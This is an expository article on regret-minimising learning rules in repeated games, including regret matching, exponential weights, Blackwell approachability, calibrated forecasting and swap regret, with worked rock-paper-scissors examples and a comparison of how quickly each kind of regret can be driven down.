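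Knowing which learning rule players use can narrow the set of possible outcomes considerably. In *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, Ahunbay and Bichler (2025) study projected gradient ascent, a rule that repeatedly shifts a player's probabilities in the direction that would most increase the payoff. They show that its outcomes satisfy linear conditions beyond those of the Hannan set, and they call distributions that meet these conditions *semicoarse* correlated equilibria. In a model of price competition where at least two firms share the lowest cost, and under a condition on the shape of profits, only Nash equilibria satisfy these conditions.

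## How does a player remove unconditional regret?

A player can remove unconditional regret by choosing actions at random, with higher probabilities for the actions that would have earned more so far. No deterministic rule works against every opponent. Blum and Mansour consider an adversary who knows the player's rule and can therefore predict each choice. In every round, the adversary gives the predicted action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1, so the player earns nothing. Over T rounds, the player must use at least one of the m actions no more than T/m times, and that action would have earned 1 in each of the other rounds. The player's average regret per round is therefore at least 1 − 1/m, however long the game lasts.

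### Fictitious play

A deterministic rule can also fail without a hostile opponent. An example is *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules, in which each player treats the others' past frequencies of play as a forecast and plays a best reply to it. *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999) points out that this is the same as playing the action with the largest unconditional regret, because every D(k) subtracts the same actual average payoff from what k would have earned. Fictitious play therefore looks like the most direct way to remove regret.

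Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give a game in which it fails. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, √2 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | √2, 1 |

Suppose the players miss each other in the first round, with row at L and column at R. Each then best-replies to the other's last move, so row switches to R, column switches to L, and they miss again. Suppose they have missed in every round so far, and let x be the share of rounds spent at (L,R), with the rest at (R,L). Row would have earned 1 − x by always playing L and √2·x by always playing R. Column would have earned 1 − x by always playing R and √2·x by always playing L. So whenever row prefers L, column prefers R, and vice versa. Since x is rational and √2 is irrational, neither player is ever indifferent, and they miss each other forever.

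Both players earn 0 in every round. The larger of 1 − x and √2·x is always at least √2/(1 + √2), or about 0.59, so neither player's largest regret falls below that. x converges to about 0.41, so each player's frequencies, taken separately, converge to the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. If the players chose independently at those frequencies, each would earn about 0.59 a round.

Fictitious players never notice this, because their choices depend on the opponent's frequencies and not on their own past earnings. They also switch abruptly, as soon as the other action becomes the better reply to those frequencies. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that the problem disappears in continuous time, where players can revise at every instant. While a player uses an action, the average regret for that action shrinks. In continuous time, that regret also remains the largest for as long as the player uses the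 action, so the largest regret shrinks too. In separate rounds, another action's regret can overtake it within a single round.

### Blackwell's theorem

A player's m regrets form a vector D with one coordinate per action. Each round produces a vector with coordinates r(k) = u(k,b) − u(a,b), and D is the average of these vectors. The player wants to steer D into the region where no coordinate is positive. With two actions, this region is the lower-left quarter of the plane.

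Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, solved the general steering problem. A set C of vectors is *approachable* if the player has a strategy that, whatever the opponent does, makes the distance between the average vector and C go to zero with probability 1. A *half-space* is everything on one side of a flat boundary, including the boundary. Blackwell proved that a closed convex set C is approachable if and only if, for every half-space containing C, the player has a mixed action whose expected vector in a single round lies in that half-space whatever the opponent plays.

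The proof shows how the player can do this. Suppose the average vector x lies outside C, and let y be the nearest point of C. The flat boundary through y, perpendicular to the line from x to y, separates x from C. The player picks a mixed action that puts the next round's expected vector on C's side. After t rounds, the new average lies 1/t of the way from the old average to the latest vector, so in expectation it moves towards the boundary, and once t is large the step is short enough to bring it closer to y. Any sideways movement adds only an amount of order 1/t² to the squared distance, and these amounts become negligible.

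The word "every" in the theorem matters because C may fail to be approachable even if it is the overlap of a few half-spaces that are each approachable (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*). In the case of regret, a player can easily hold the regret for any one action k at zero by always playing k, but that does not control the other regrets. To control them together, the player must be able to hold down every weighted sum of the regrets with nonnegative weights.

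### Regret matching

Write D⁺(k) for D(k) if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The nearest point of the target region to D has the same coordinates as D, except that zeros replace the positive ones. The line from that point to D therefore has direction D⁺. With u(p,b) for the expected payoff from a mix p, Blackwell's condition is that for every b,

$$\sum_k D^+(k)\,\big[u(k,b)-u(p,b)\big]\;\le\;0.$$

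Now let the player choose actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets:

$$p(k)=\frac{D^+(k)}{\sum_j D^+(j)}.$$

Dividing the condition by the sum of the positive regrets makes its left-hand side Σp(k)u(k,b) − u(p,b), which is zero by the definition of u(p,b). So the condition holds with equality whatever the others play. This is the unconditional version of Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching. The next round's expected regret vector has no component pointing away from the target region, and including it in the average reduces the weight of the regret already there.

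The same cancellation bounds the regret. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each round adds r(k) to the *total* regret tD(k) for action k, so the square of its positive part grows by at most 2tD⁺(k)r(k) + r(k)². The first terms cancel in expectation when summed over the actions. The second terms add at most m − 1, because r is zero for the action the player used and between −1 and 1 for the others. After T rounds, the expected sum of squares is therefore at most (m − 1)T, and the expected largest positive average regret is at most √((m − 1)/T). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.014.

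The argument holds even if the opponents know the rule, the history and the current probabilities, as long as they choose without seeing the player's random draw for the round.

### Five rounds by hand

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) works through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The table continues the example for three more rounds. Regrets are totals, since dividing them all by the number of rounds would not change the probabilities. Values are always in the order rock, paper, scissors.

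| Round | Player | Opponent | Payoff | Added regret | Total regret | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | −1 | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Paper | 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 4 | Scissors | Paper | 1 | −2, −1, 0 | −2, 2, 3 | 0, 2/5, 3/5 |
| 5 | Scissors | Scissors | 0 | 1, −1, 0 | −1, 1, 3 | 0, 1/4, 3/4 |

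In the first round, the player's rock lost to paper. Paper would have tied, a gain of 1, and scissors would have won, a gain of 2, so the player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. After five rounds the player has earned −1 in total. Always playing scissors would have earned 2, so the regret for scissors is 3. That is an average of 0.6 per round, down from 2 after the first round.

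An opponent who understood the rule could work out the player's probabilities and exploit any bias towards one action. Neller and Lanctot warn that regret matching alone would therefore not minimise expected regret, but this does not follow. An opponent who knew the final row's probabilities would play rock, and the player would lose half a point on average. But in that round the regret for paper would rise by 1.5 in expectation and the regret for scissors would fall by 0.5. Weighted by their current totals of 1 and 3, these changes cancel, and the player moves towards paper, which beats rock. The opponent also cannot win this way in the long run. Some fixed action earns at least 0 on average against any frequencies of rock, paper and scissors, so a player whose regret vanishes cannot keep an average below 0.

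### Exponential weights

The other standard rule is *exponential weights*, also known as Hedge. Each action starts with weight 1, and after each round the player multiplies its weight by an amount that depends on what it would have earned:

$$w_{t+1}(k)=w_t(k)\,e^{\eta\,u(k,b_t)},\qquad p_t(k)=\frac{w_t(k)}{W_t},\qquad W_t=\sum_j w_t(j).$$

The number η > 0 sets how strongly the player reacts. Unlike regret matching, the rule gives every action a positive probability and does not depend on what the player actually earned. With η = 1 and payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the next probabilities after the opponent's five moves in the table would be about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whichever actions the player had drawn.

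The proof of its bound tracks the total weight W. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let G(k) be what action k would have earned over T rounds. The total starts at W_1 = m and ends at W_{T+1}, which is at least the weight of k alone, e^{ηG(k)}. So ln(W_{T+1}/W_1) is at least ηG(k) − ln m.

In each round, the total grows by the factor Σp_t(k)e^{ηu(k,b_t)}. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random quantities in a bounded range, puts the logarithm of this factor at no more than ηu(p_t,b_t) + η²/8. Adding up the rounds, comparing the two estimates and dividing by η gives

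$$G(k)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(p_t,b_t)\;\le\;\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With the best choice of η, √(8 ln m / T), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that total regret is at most √((T/2) ln m). With three actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 74, or 0.0074 a round. The bound compares action k with the player's expected payoff, and luck in the actual draws adds an amount of order √T. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, increasing by a factor of only about 1.7 from ten actions to a thousand.

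That choice of η requires knowing T in advance. A player who doesn't know it can use √(8 ln m / t) in round t, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the bound then roughly doubles. The growth with √T is unavoidable. Blum and Mansour consider two actions, with a fair coin deciding in each round which one has a payoff of 1. Every rule has an expected total payoff of T/2, but by chance one action's total typically exceeds T/2 by order √T.

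### A family of rules

Regret matching belongs to a class of strategies that Hart and Mas-Colell build from a *potential*, a function P of the regret vector that acts as a generalised distance from the target region. The player chooses probabilities proportional to the gradient of P, the direction in which P rises fastest. Two conditions are enough to remove unconditional regret against any opponents. Outside the target region, P must have a continuous gradient, and the regrets weighted by the player's probabilities must have a positive sum. The second condition means that the player's mix would have earned more against the others' past frequencies of play than the player actually earned, though it need not be the best reply to them.

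If P is the ordinary distance to the region, the result is regret matching. Other distances give probabilities proportional to a fixed power of the positive regrets. After the five rounds above, squaring the regrets would give paper a probability of 1/10 and scissors 9/10, instead of 1/4 and 3/4. Higher powers put more weight on the action with the largest regret, and as the power goes to infinity the rule becomes fictitious play. As the power goes to zero, the player gives equal probability to every action with positive regret.

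Both limits fail because their potentials have corners where the probabilities jump. Hart and Mas-Colell show that an opponent can exploit these jumps in a game where both players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. If a player mixes equally over all actions with positive regret, the opponent can choose each move according to which regrets are currently positive. Hart and Mas-Colell's calculation implies that the player's larger regret then stays at about 1/4 or more. The probabilities must also come from a single potential. In another of their examples, the target is a single point, and the chosen directions vary continuously and always point away from it, but they are not the gradient of any function. The average vector spirals and never reaches the target.

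Exponential weights come from the potential (1/η) ln Σe^{ηtD(k)}, which uses the total regrets tD(k). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse both rules with the same argument. The sum of the next round's expected regrets, weighted by the potential's gradient, is never positive, so the potential can grow only through second-order terms.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no rule satisfying their conditions can ignore the player's realised average payoff when choosing its probabilities. *Smooth fictitious play*, which Fudenberg and Levine proposed in 1995, ignores it, so with a fixed amount of smoothing it guarantees only that regret ends up below some small ε. Exponential weights are a version of this rule if η shrinks in proportion to 1/t. If η stays fixed instead, the bound above still allows an average regret of η/8 in the long run. Letting η shrink like 1/√t makes both the ε and the η/8 vanish,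 but the rule then depends on the date as well as on the regrets.

### What the rules guarantee

If a player uses regret matching, or exponential weights with η shrinking like 1/√t, then with probability 1 every positive unconditional regret goes to zero, whatever the other players do. This holds even if the game changes from round to round. Hart and Mas-Colell require only that payoffs stay bounded and that the player learns after each round which game it was and what the others played. Other versions work for a player who sees only their own payoffs. They replace the regrets with estimates, which count an action's payoff only in the rounds when the player used that action and divide it by the probability of choosing that action.

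If all players use rules with this guarantee, even different ones, their joint play approaches the Hannan set. Neller and Lanctot's procedure tracks only unconditional regrets, so it is not guaranteed to converge to a correlated equilibrium, although they write that it does. The corresponding rule for correlated equilibria uses the invariant distribution of a matrix of conditional regrets.

Regret matching does more than guarantee that regret vanishes. If a player's largest regret is below ε, any action with positive regret would have earned more than the player's actual average, and no action would have earned more than ε above that average. Every action with positive regret is therefore within ε of a best reply to the others' past play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use this to show that regret matching comes to resemble fictitious play as regret vanishes, but, unlike fictitious play, it removes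 regret. Regret matching also steers players away from strictly dominated actions. If some alternative always earns at least δ more than an action, that action is never within δ of a best reply, so a player whose largest regret is positive but below δ does not use it. This rules out the scripted play of penalised duplicates.

### When no regret is positive

Regret matching doesn't specify an action when every regret is zero or negative, as in the first round. The guarantee holds whatever the player does then, because the vector of average regrets is already in the target region and one round can move it only slightly. The player needs another rule only until the first positive regret appears. From then on, the player chooses only actions with positive regret, and since playing an action leaves its own total regret unchanged, at least one regret is positive in every later round.

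That instruction can still affect later play. Suppose two drivers, who earn 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise, both keep left on the first day. Each has a regret of 0 for left and −1 for right. Neller and Lanctot have players choose uniformly at random here, so the drivers would choose different sides on the second day with probability 1/2. Under one of Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's alternatives, a best reply to past play, both would keep left forever. If the drivers may choose freely, they could alternate between left and right together. They would then match every day, while either fixed side would have matched only half the time. Both regrets would approach −1/2, and the drivers would never need to use the rule.

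Hart and Mas-Colell rule out the last case by requiring a player whose largest regret is exactly zero to choose an action with zero regret. The largest regret then never becomes negative, so it converges to exactly zero, and the player does no better in the long run than the best fixed action. In the four-action game where the players profited by dividing their time between (1,1) and (2,2), regret matching breaks the agreement after one round. After playing (1,1), each player regrets only not having chosen 3, so both play 3 next with certainty and earn nothing.

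## How does a player remove conditional regret?

Choosing actions in proportion to their unconditional regrets does not generally remove conditional regret. When a player acts, the total unconditional regret for every other action can change, but the total used to compute D(j,k) can change only if the player chooses j. The player's own probabilities therefore determine which conditional regrets the next round is likely to affect, and a rule that removes them must account for this. Three constructions remove conditional regret against any opponent. They have different starting points, but each uses a probability distribution that would stay the same if the player carried out the suggested replacements.

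### The invariant distribution

The player now has to steer all m(m − 1) conditional regrets into the region where none is positive. With D⁺(j,k) for the positive part of D(j,k), Blackwell's theorem asks for a mix p such that, for every b,

$$\sum_{j,k} D^+(j,k)\,p(j)\,\big[u(k,b)-u(j,b)\big]\;\le\;0.$$

The factor p(j) appears because replacing j by k matters only when the player plays j. Each payoff u(j,b) occurs several times in this sum, with a plus sign where j is the substitute and a minus sign where j is the action replaced. Its total coefficient is the difference between the two sides of the following equation, which Hart and Mas-Colell require p to satisfy for every action j:

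$$\sum_k p(k)\,D^+(k,j)\;=\;p(j)\sum_k D^+(j,k).$$

All the coefficients are then zero, so Blackwell's condition holds with equality whatever the other players do. Foster and Vohra use equations of the same form, which they call "flow conservation". If probability flows from j to k at a rate proportional to the regret for having played j rather than k, each action receives as much probability as it loses.

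To see why such a p works, suppose the player draws an action j from p and then replaces it by k with probability D⁺(j,k)/μ, where μ is large enough that the replacement probabilities add up to at most 1. By the equations, the final action also has distribution p, so p is an *invariant distribution* of the replacement process. The replacements therefore leave the player's expected payoff unchanged, whatever the other players do.

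An invariant distribution, one that the replacement step leaves unchanged, always exists. The player can start from any distribution and average it with those produced by the next n − 1 replacement steps. Applying the step to this average only replaces the first distribution with a new last one, so the change shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Any limit of these averages as n grows is therefore invariant. In practice, the player finds an invariant distribution by solving m linear equations.

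### A worked case

After the five rounds of rock-paper-scissors in the last section, the player had positive conditional regret for playing rock rather than paper, rock rather than scissors, and paper rather than scissors, but none for playing scissors. All the flow ended at scissors, so the only invariant distribution was to play scissors with certainty. An opponent who knew this would play rock in the sixth round. The total conditional regrets after that round would be as follows.

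| Action played | Rock instead | Paper instead | Scissors instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | 1 | 2 |
| Paper | −1 | – | 1 |
| Scissors | 1 | 2 | – |

Rock gives up three times its probability and receives the probability of scissors, so scissors must be three times as likely as rock. Paper gives up its own probability and receives that of rock plus twice that of scissors, so paper must be seven times as likely as rock. The player therefore chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/11, 7/11 and 3/11.

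Suppose the opponent plays rock again. The expected gains, weighted by the total regrets, are 1/11 from replacing rock with paper, −2/11 from replacing rock with scissors, −14/11 from replacing paper with scissors, 3/11 from replacing scissors with rock, and 12/11 from replacing scissors with paper. They sum to zero, as they would if the opponent played paper or scissors.

The columns of the table add up to the unconditional regrets of 0, 3 and 3, so unconditional regret matching would play paper and scissors with probability 1/2 each. The same weighted sum would then be 1.5 against rock. That mix satisfies Blackwell's condition for the unconditional regrets but not for the conditional ones.

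There can be more than one invariant distribution. In the three-number game from the first section, the only positive regrets were for playing 1 instead of 2 and for playing 2 instead of 1, and they were equal. So any mix that gives 1 and 2 the same probability is invariant, including always playing 3. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that, whichever invariant distribution the player uses in each round, all positive conditional regrets go to zero with probability 1. This holds however the other players behave, provided they choose without seeing the player's current draw.

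### One learner for each action

*From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) reaches the same goal by reusing rules that remove only unconditional regret. The player runs one copy of such a rule for each of the m actions. The copy for action i handles the player's regret for having played i instead of another action.

In each round, the copy for i produces a mix q_i over all the actions. The player then finds a distribution p that satisfies

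$$p(k)=\sum_i p(i)\,q_i(k)\qquad\text{for every } k,$$

and draws an action from it. Drawing directly from p gives the same result as first choosing a copy i with probability p(i) and then drawing from that copy's mix. After the round, the player reports payoffs back to the copies, multiplying every payoff by p(i) before passing it to the copy for i. A copy whose action the player was unlikely to use therefore learns little from that round.

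The table shows one round of rock-paper-scissors with invented mixes. The opponent plays rock, so rock earns 0, paper 1 and scissors −1.

| Copy for | Its mix over rock, paper, scissors | Player's probability for the action | Scaled expected payoff of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| Paper | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Scissors | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 2/5 | −1/10 |

The last column adds up to zero, which is also the player's expected payoff from playing paper and scissors with probability 2/5 each. This equality holds in every round because p is invariant, and the proof depends on it. Suppose each copy guarantees that its total regret never exceeds B. For the copy responsible for i, this means that no fixed substitute F(i) would have earned more than B above what the copy's own mixes earned on the scaled payoffs. Adding these guarantees over the m copies gives

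$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i p_t(i)\,u(F(i),b_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(p_t,b_t)\;\le\;mB.$$

The first sum is what the player would have earned in expectation by making every replacement in F, and the second is what the player expected to earn. This holds for any such rule F, so total swap regret is at most mB, apart from luck in the draws. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, B is about 74 for exponential weights, so swap regret is at most about 0.022 per round.

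Hart and Mas-Colell's rule needs a particular matrix built from the player's regrets. Blum and Mansour can instead use any rule with a guarantee on unconditional regret as a black box, including one designed for a special setting.

### Learning which replacement to make

In *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008) extend this idea by treating each possible replacement map as an action and running a single unconditional-regret learner on the maps. A map φ turns any mix p into another mix φ(p). In round t the learner produces a map φ_t, and the player plays a *fixed point* of φ_t, meaning a mix p_t with φ_t(p_t) = p_t. After the round, the player credits every map φ with the payoff that φ(p_t) would have earned.

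The learner's choice φ_t is scored on φ_t(p_t), which equals p_t, so the learner's payoff is the player's payoff. The learner's regret for not having always chosen φ therefore equals the player's regret for not having always applied φ, and if the learner's regret vanishes, so does the player's. An approximate fixed point is enough, provided the errors become small. Gordon and colleagues allow an error of 1/√t in round t, so the accumulated error grows no faster than √T.

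The choice of maps determines the kind of regret. If each map sends all mixes to a single mix, its fixed point is that mix, and the procedure is an ordinary rule for unconditional regret. If the maps are all the linear ones, each map is a table with one row of probabilities per action, and the procedure is very similar to the method with m copies. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) gives the fixed-point condition for a learner that mixes over any finite set of maps and derives the fixed point's existence from Brouwer's theorem. The invariant-distribution rule is also a special case. If the maps are the single replacements of j by k and the learner weights them by their positive regrets, the condition becomes Hart and Mas-Colell's flow equations.

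This generality matters most in games where an action is a point in a continuous region, such as a plan for dividing resources. In these games, Gordon and colleagues find several distinct kinds of regret between unconditional and swap regret, each with its own equilibria. Their method requires efficient ways to learn over the maps and to find fixed points. For linear maps, fixed points can be found with linear algebra. Later work has loosened these requirements. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, give a reduction that does not need a finite number of actions. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) keeps the guarantee of Gordon and colleagues without requiring fixed points.

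### Best replies to calibrated forecasts

Foster and Vohra had started somewhere else, with a player who forecasts what the others will do and plays a best reply. A forecast f gives a probability f(b) to each combination b of the others' actions. Let N(f) be the number of rounds so far in which the player made forecast f, and let ρ(f,b) be the share of those rounds in which the others actually played b. The forecasts are calibrated if the average error

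$$C_t=\sum_b\sum_f \frac{N(f)}{t}\,\big|\rho(f,b)-f(b)\big|$$

goes to zero. Getting the overall frequencies right is not enough. Suppose a player gives heads a 30 per cent chance in half the rounds and 60 per cent in the other half, and heads comes up in 40 and 50 per cent of them respectively. Both the average forecast and the overall frequency are 45 per cent, but C is 0.2, half of it from heads and half from tails.

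Calibration limits conditional regret. The rounds in which the player chose j can be grouped by forecast. In each group, j was a best reply to the forecast f, so no k would have earned more on average if the others had played with frequencies f. If they actually played with frequencies ρ, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then replacing j by k in that group gains at most the sum of the absolute differences between ρ and f. Adding up the groups shows that D(j,k) is at most C. So if C goes to zero, any positive conditional regret does too.

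The grouping works only if the player always gives the same reply to the same forecast, which means breaking ties the same way every time. Foster and Vohra show what can otherwise go wrong with the run of matching pennies from the first section, which the mismatcher always loses. Both players forecast a 50 per cent chance of heads in every round, and both forecasts are calibrated. Since either side is a best reply, each player can show tails in odd rounds and heads in even ones. The opponent then shows heads whenever the mismatcher does, but the forecasts still count as calibrated because they are the same in every round and so are tested only against the frequency of heads over all rounds.

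The player still needs forecasts that stay calibrated against any opponent, and no deterministic method can produce them. An opponent who can work out the forecast could show tails whenever the forecast gives heads a probability of at least 1/2, and heads otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 1/2.

Foster and Vohra solve the problem by choosing forecasts at random. The player picks each forecast from a finite grid and scores it by its squared distance from what the others then do. Over the rounds with a given forecast, the actual frequency would have minimised the average squared error. If the player said 30 per cent and heads came up in half of those rounds, saying 50 per cent instead would have reduced the average squared error for heads by 0.04. A forecaster with no conditional regret for having used one grid point rather than another is therefore calibrated, up to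 the spacing of the grid. To remove that regret, the player draws each forecast from an invariant distribution, which satisfies the flow conservation equations with forecasts in place of actions.

So the route through forecasts removes conditional regret by first solving another conditional-regret problem, usually a much larger one. The grid has to become finer as the game goes on, and Hart and Mas-Colell note that the player must therefore find invariant distributions for larger and larger matrices, whereas the matrix in their own method always has m rows and m columns. With more than two players, each forecast must also cover the joint play of all the others. But a player might want calibration for reasons unrelated to regret, and it has other uses. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster have all players respond to one public forecast that satisfies a weaker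 form of calibration, which a deterministic method can achieve. The record of play then approaches the set of mixtures of Nash equilibria, which can be smaller than the set of correlated equilibria.

### Regret matching with inertia

Solving a system of equations in every round is a lot to ask of a player who is supposed to be following a simple rule of thumb. The main result of Hart and Mas-Colell's paper concerns a procedure that avoids it. If j was the player's last action, the player switches to each other action k with probability

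$$\frac{D^+(j,k)}{\mu}$$

and otherwise plays j again. The number μ stays fixed throughout and must be large enough to leave some probability of staying. Any μ greater than m − 1 times the largest possible difference between two of the player's payoffs against the same b is sufficient.

In the six rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the payoff difference is at most 2 and there are two other actions, so μ must exceed 4. This example uses μ = 5. The player last played scissors, and the average regrets for having played scissors rather than rock and paper are 1/6 and 2/6. The player switches to rock with probability 1/30, switches to paper with probability 1/15, and plays scissors again with probability 9/10. Regrets for having played rock or paper don't affect the player's choices until the player next uses one of those actions.

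These are the same replacement probabilities that defined the invariant distribution. If they stayed fixed and the player kept applying them, the probabilities of playing the three actions would approach 1/11, 7/11 and 3/11. In the game the replacement probabilities change, but slowly, because one more round shifts an average over t rounds only by an amount of order 1/t. The player therefore approximates the invariant distribution by playing this way, without calculating it.

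Hart and Mas-Colell's proof makes this precise by analyzing blocks of rounds instead of single rounds. A block must be long enough for the player's actions to settle near the invariant distribution, yet short enough for the regrets to stay almost constant. Around the millionth round of the game, a block contains roughly 400 rounds. Within a block, the coefficient of u(j,b) in Blackwell's condition is no longer zero but proportional to the difference between the probability of being at j after w steps and after w + 1 steps. This difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√w.

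### Why the player must sometimes stay put

That last step fails if the player switches for certain whenever some alternative to the last action has positive regret. Suppose two drivers follow this rule, and each earns 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. On the first day, one keeps left and the other right. Each regrets not having chosen the other side, so both switch and are mismatched again. They keep switching forever, earning nothing, and each driver's two conditional regrets stay near 1/2. No distribution over the two mismatched combinations is a correlated equilibrium, since a driver told to keep left would know that the other was keeping right and would gain by switching.

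Inertia breaks the cycle. Suppose μ = 2 and the drivers have failed to match for an even number of days, so that all their regrets are 1/2. Each then switches with probability 1/4, and they match if exactly one of them switches, which has probability 3/8. Old regrets may still lead to a mismatch later, but each day of matching reduces the regret for the side they are on.

Each driver's position in the faulty version depends on whether the number of days is odd or even, so one extra step always changes it. If there is some chance of staying put, the number of actual switches in a long block is random, and an extra step hardly affects where the player is likely to be. Hart and Mas-Colell stress that the rule needs only this chance of staying put. It can give probability zero to an action that offers no improvement on the last one, whereas many learning rules depend on occasional random experiments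 with every action.

### Guarantees that depend on the other players

If every player uses regret matching with inertia, with probability 1 all their positive conditional regrets go to zero and the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The invariant-distribution rule's guarantee is *universal*, meaning that it holds whatever the other players do.

Inertia makes a player predictable, and an opponent can exploit this. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies uses the rule, and the mismatcher always shows the side opposite to the matcher's previous choice. The matcher then wins only by switching. If the matcher's positive regrets went to zero, the probability of switching would too, and the matcher would lose nearly every round. But the matcher's two conditional regrets add up to the share of rounds lost minus the share won, which would then be close to 1, so the regrets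 cannot vanish. With μ = 2, regrets of 1/3 each sustain themselves, because the matcher switches and wins in a sixth of the rounds and loses the rest, whereas tossing a coin would have won half.

A matcher who used the invariant distribution would be safe from this opponent. With two actions, that distribution sets the probability of heads in proportion to the regret for having played tails rather than heads, and the formula does not include the previous choice.

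Hart and Mas-Colell regard opponents who could keep the regrets positive as too sophisticated for a study of simple adaptive behaviour. The mismatcher above, however, needs to remember only one move. It is dangerous because it reacts so strongly to that move. Cahn (2004), in *General procedures leading to correlated equilibria*, therefore requires the effect of any single action on the others to fade as the game gets longer. If two histories differ only in what the player did in round t, the probabilities of the others' actions w rounds later may differ by at most f(w)/g(t), where f can be any function and g must grow without limit. Cahn calls such opponents "not too sophisticated" and proves that, against them, regret matching with inertia removes the player's conditional regret even if nobody else uses it.

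Opponents who ignore the player's actions meet the condition. So do opponents who also use regret matching with inertia, because one action changes an average regret only by an amount of order 1/t. The condition also allows opponents to coordinate with one another. The mismatcher fails the condition, because changing the matcher's last action always changes the mismatcher's next one, however long they have been playing. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. Fictitious play can fail too, because one more observation can switch a nearly indifferent player from one action to another.

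The proof with blocks requires the condition because it treats the player's moves and the others' moves within a block as nearly independent, which is true if everyone's switching probabilities are almost constant. Cahn shows that it is enough for the others to respond weakly to each of the player's moves. The same result covers rules whose switching probabilities depend on the regrets in other ways, much as the potentials of the last section extended unconditional regret matching.

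### Players who see only their own payoffs

All these rules assume that the player can work out what other actions would have earned. Hart and Mas-Colell also describe a version of regret matching with inertia for players who neither know the game nor see what the others do. As in the unconditional case, estimates take the place of the regrets:

$$C(j,k)=\frac{1}{t}\Big[\sum_{\tau\le t:\;a_\tau=k}\frac{p_\tau(j)}{p_\tau(k)}\,u_\tau-\sum_{\tau\le t:\;a_\tau=j}u_\tau\Big].$$

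Here u_τ is the player's payoff in round τ, and p_τ(j) and p_τ(k) are the probabilities the player assigned to j and k in that round. If these were 0.6 and 0.2, a payoff from k counts three times. With these weights, the first sum equals, on average, what k would have earned in the rounds when the player chose j.

The estimate needs p(k) to be positive, so a player who relies on it can no longer drop an action just because it shows no regret, and has to keep experimenting. Hart and Mas-Colell note that if players choose an action at random with a fixed probability, the record of play approaches only the correlated ε-equilibria, even when the players know the game. The rarer the experiments, the smaller ε is. With suitable modifications, the record still approaches the exact correlated equilibria when all players use the version based on their own payoffs. Blum and Mansour likewise adapt their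 reduction to players who see only the payoff of the action they chose.

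## How much harder is conditional regret to remove?

Against an adversary, a player needs about twice as many rounds to bring every conditional regret below a given target as to bring every unconditional regret below it. Swap regret, which adds up the mistakes on all the player's actions, is much harder to reduce. Under the standard guarantee, a player with m actions needs about m times as many rounds, and newer algorithms avoid that factor only at low accuracy. When all players use a suitable rule, every kind of regret can shrink much faster.

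### Rounds needed against an adversary

With payoffs between 0 and 1, exponential weights over K options have an average regret of at most √(ln K / (2T)) after T rounds, so average regret falls to ε within ln K / (2ε²) rounds. The options can be replacement maps instead of actions, as in Gordon and colleagues' construction, and K is then the number of maps. For a player with m actions, ln K is ln m for unconditional regret, just under 2 ln m for conditional regret and m ln m for swap regret.

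| Regret below 0.1 | Maps | Rounds with 10 actions | Rounds with 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | m | 115 | 460 |
| Conditional | m(m − 1) | 225 | 920 |
| Swap | m^m | 1,150 | 4.6 million |

A learner over m^m maps is impractical for all but the smallest games, but Blum and Mansour's m copies achieve a bound of the same order. The simple bound in the last section, m times the regret of one copy, was larger than necessary. The copy for action i receives payoffs scaled by the probability of i, so its regret is about √(T_i ln m), where T_i is the expected number of rounds in which the player uses i. The T_i add up to T, so the total regret is at most about √(mT ln m), which occurs when the T_i are all equal.

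With many actions, every conditional regret can be small while swap regret is large, so the low figures for conditional regret are less impressive than they look. Peng and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* that players who learn nothing and mix evenly over m actions keep every conditional regret to at most 1/m.

### Actions and mixes

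The factor m is unavoidable for a player who must commit to an action in each round and whose regret depends on the actions drawn. Blum and Mansour proved a lower bound of order √(mT), and Peng and Rubinstein credit them and Ito (2020) with matching the upper bound. Chance alone can produce this much regret. Suppose an adversary gets the player to spread T rounds evenly over m actions, with payoffs decided by coin tosses. In the T/m rounds where the player uses a given action, some substitute would have earned about √(T/m) more by luck. Summed over the m actions, these differences come to about √(mT).

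If regret depends on the player's mixes instead, these samples are no longer separate. An even mix gives every action the same weight in every round, so the same substitute is best for every action and its chance advantage counts only once. Blum and Mansour asked whether a player could do better under this measure. In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein and, independently, Dagan and colleagues showed that one can, using very similar algorithms.

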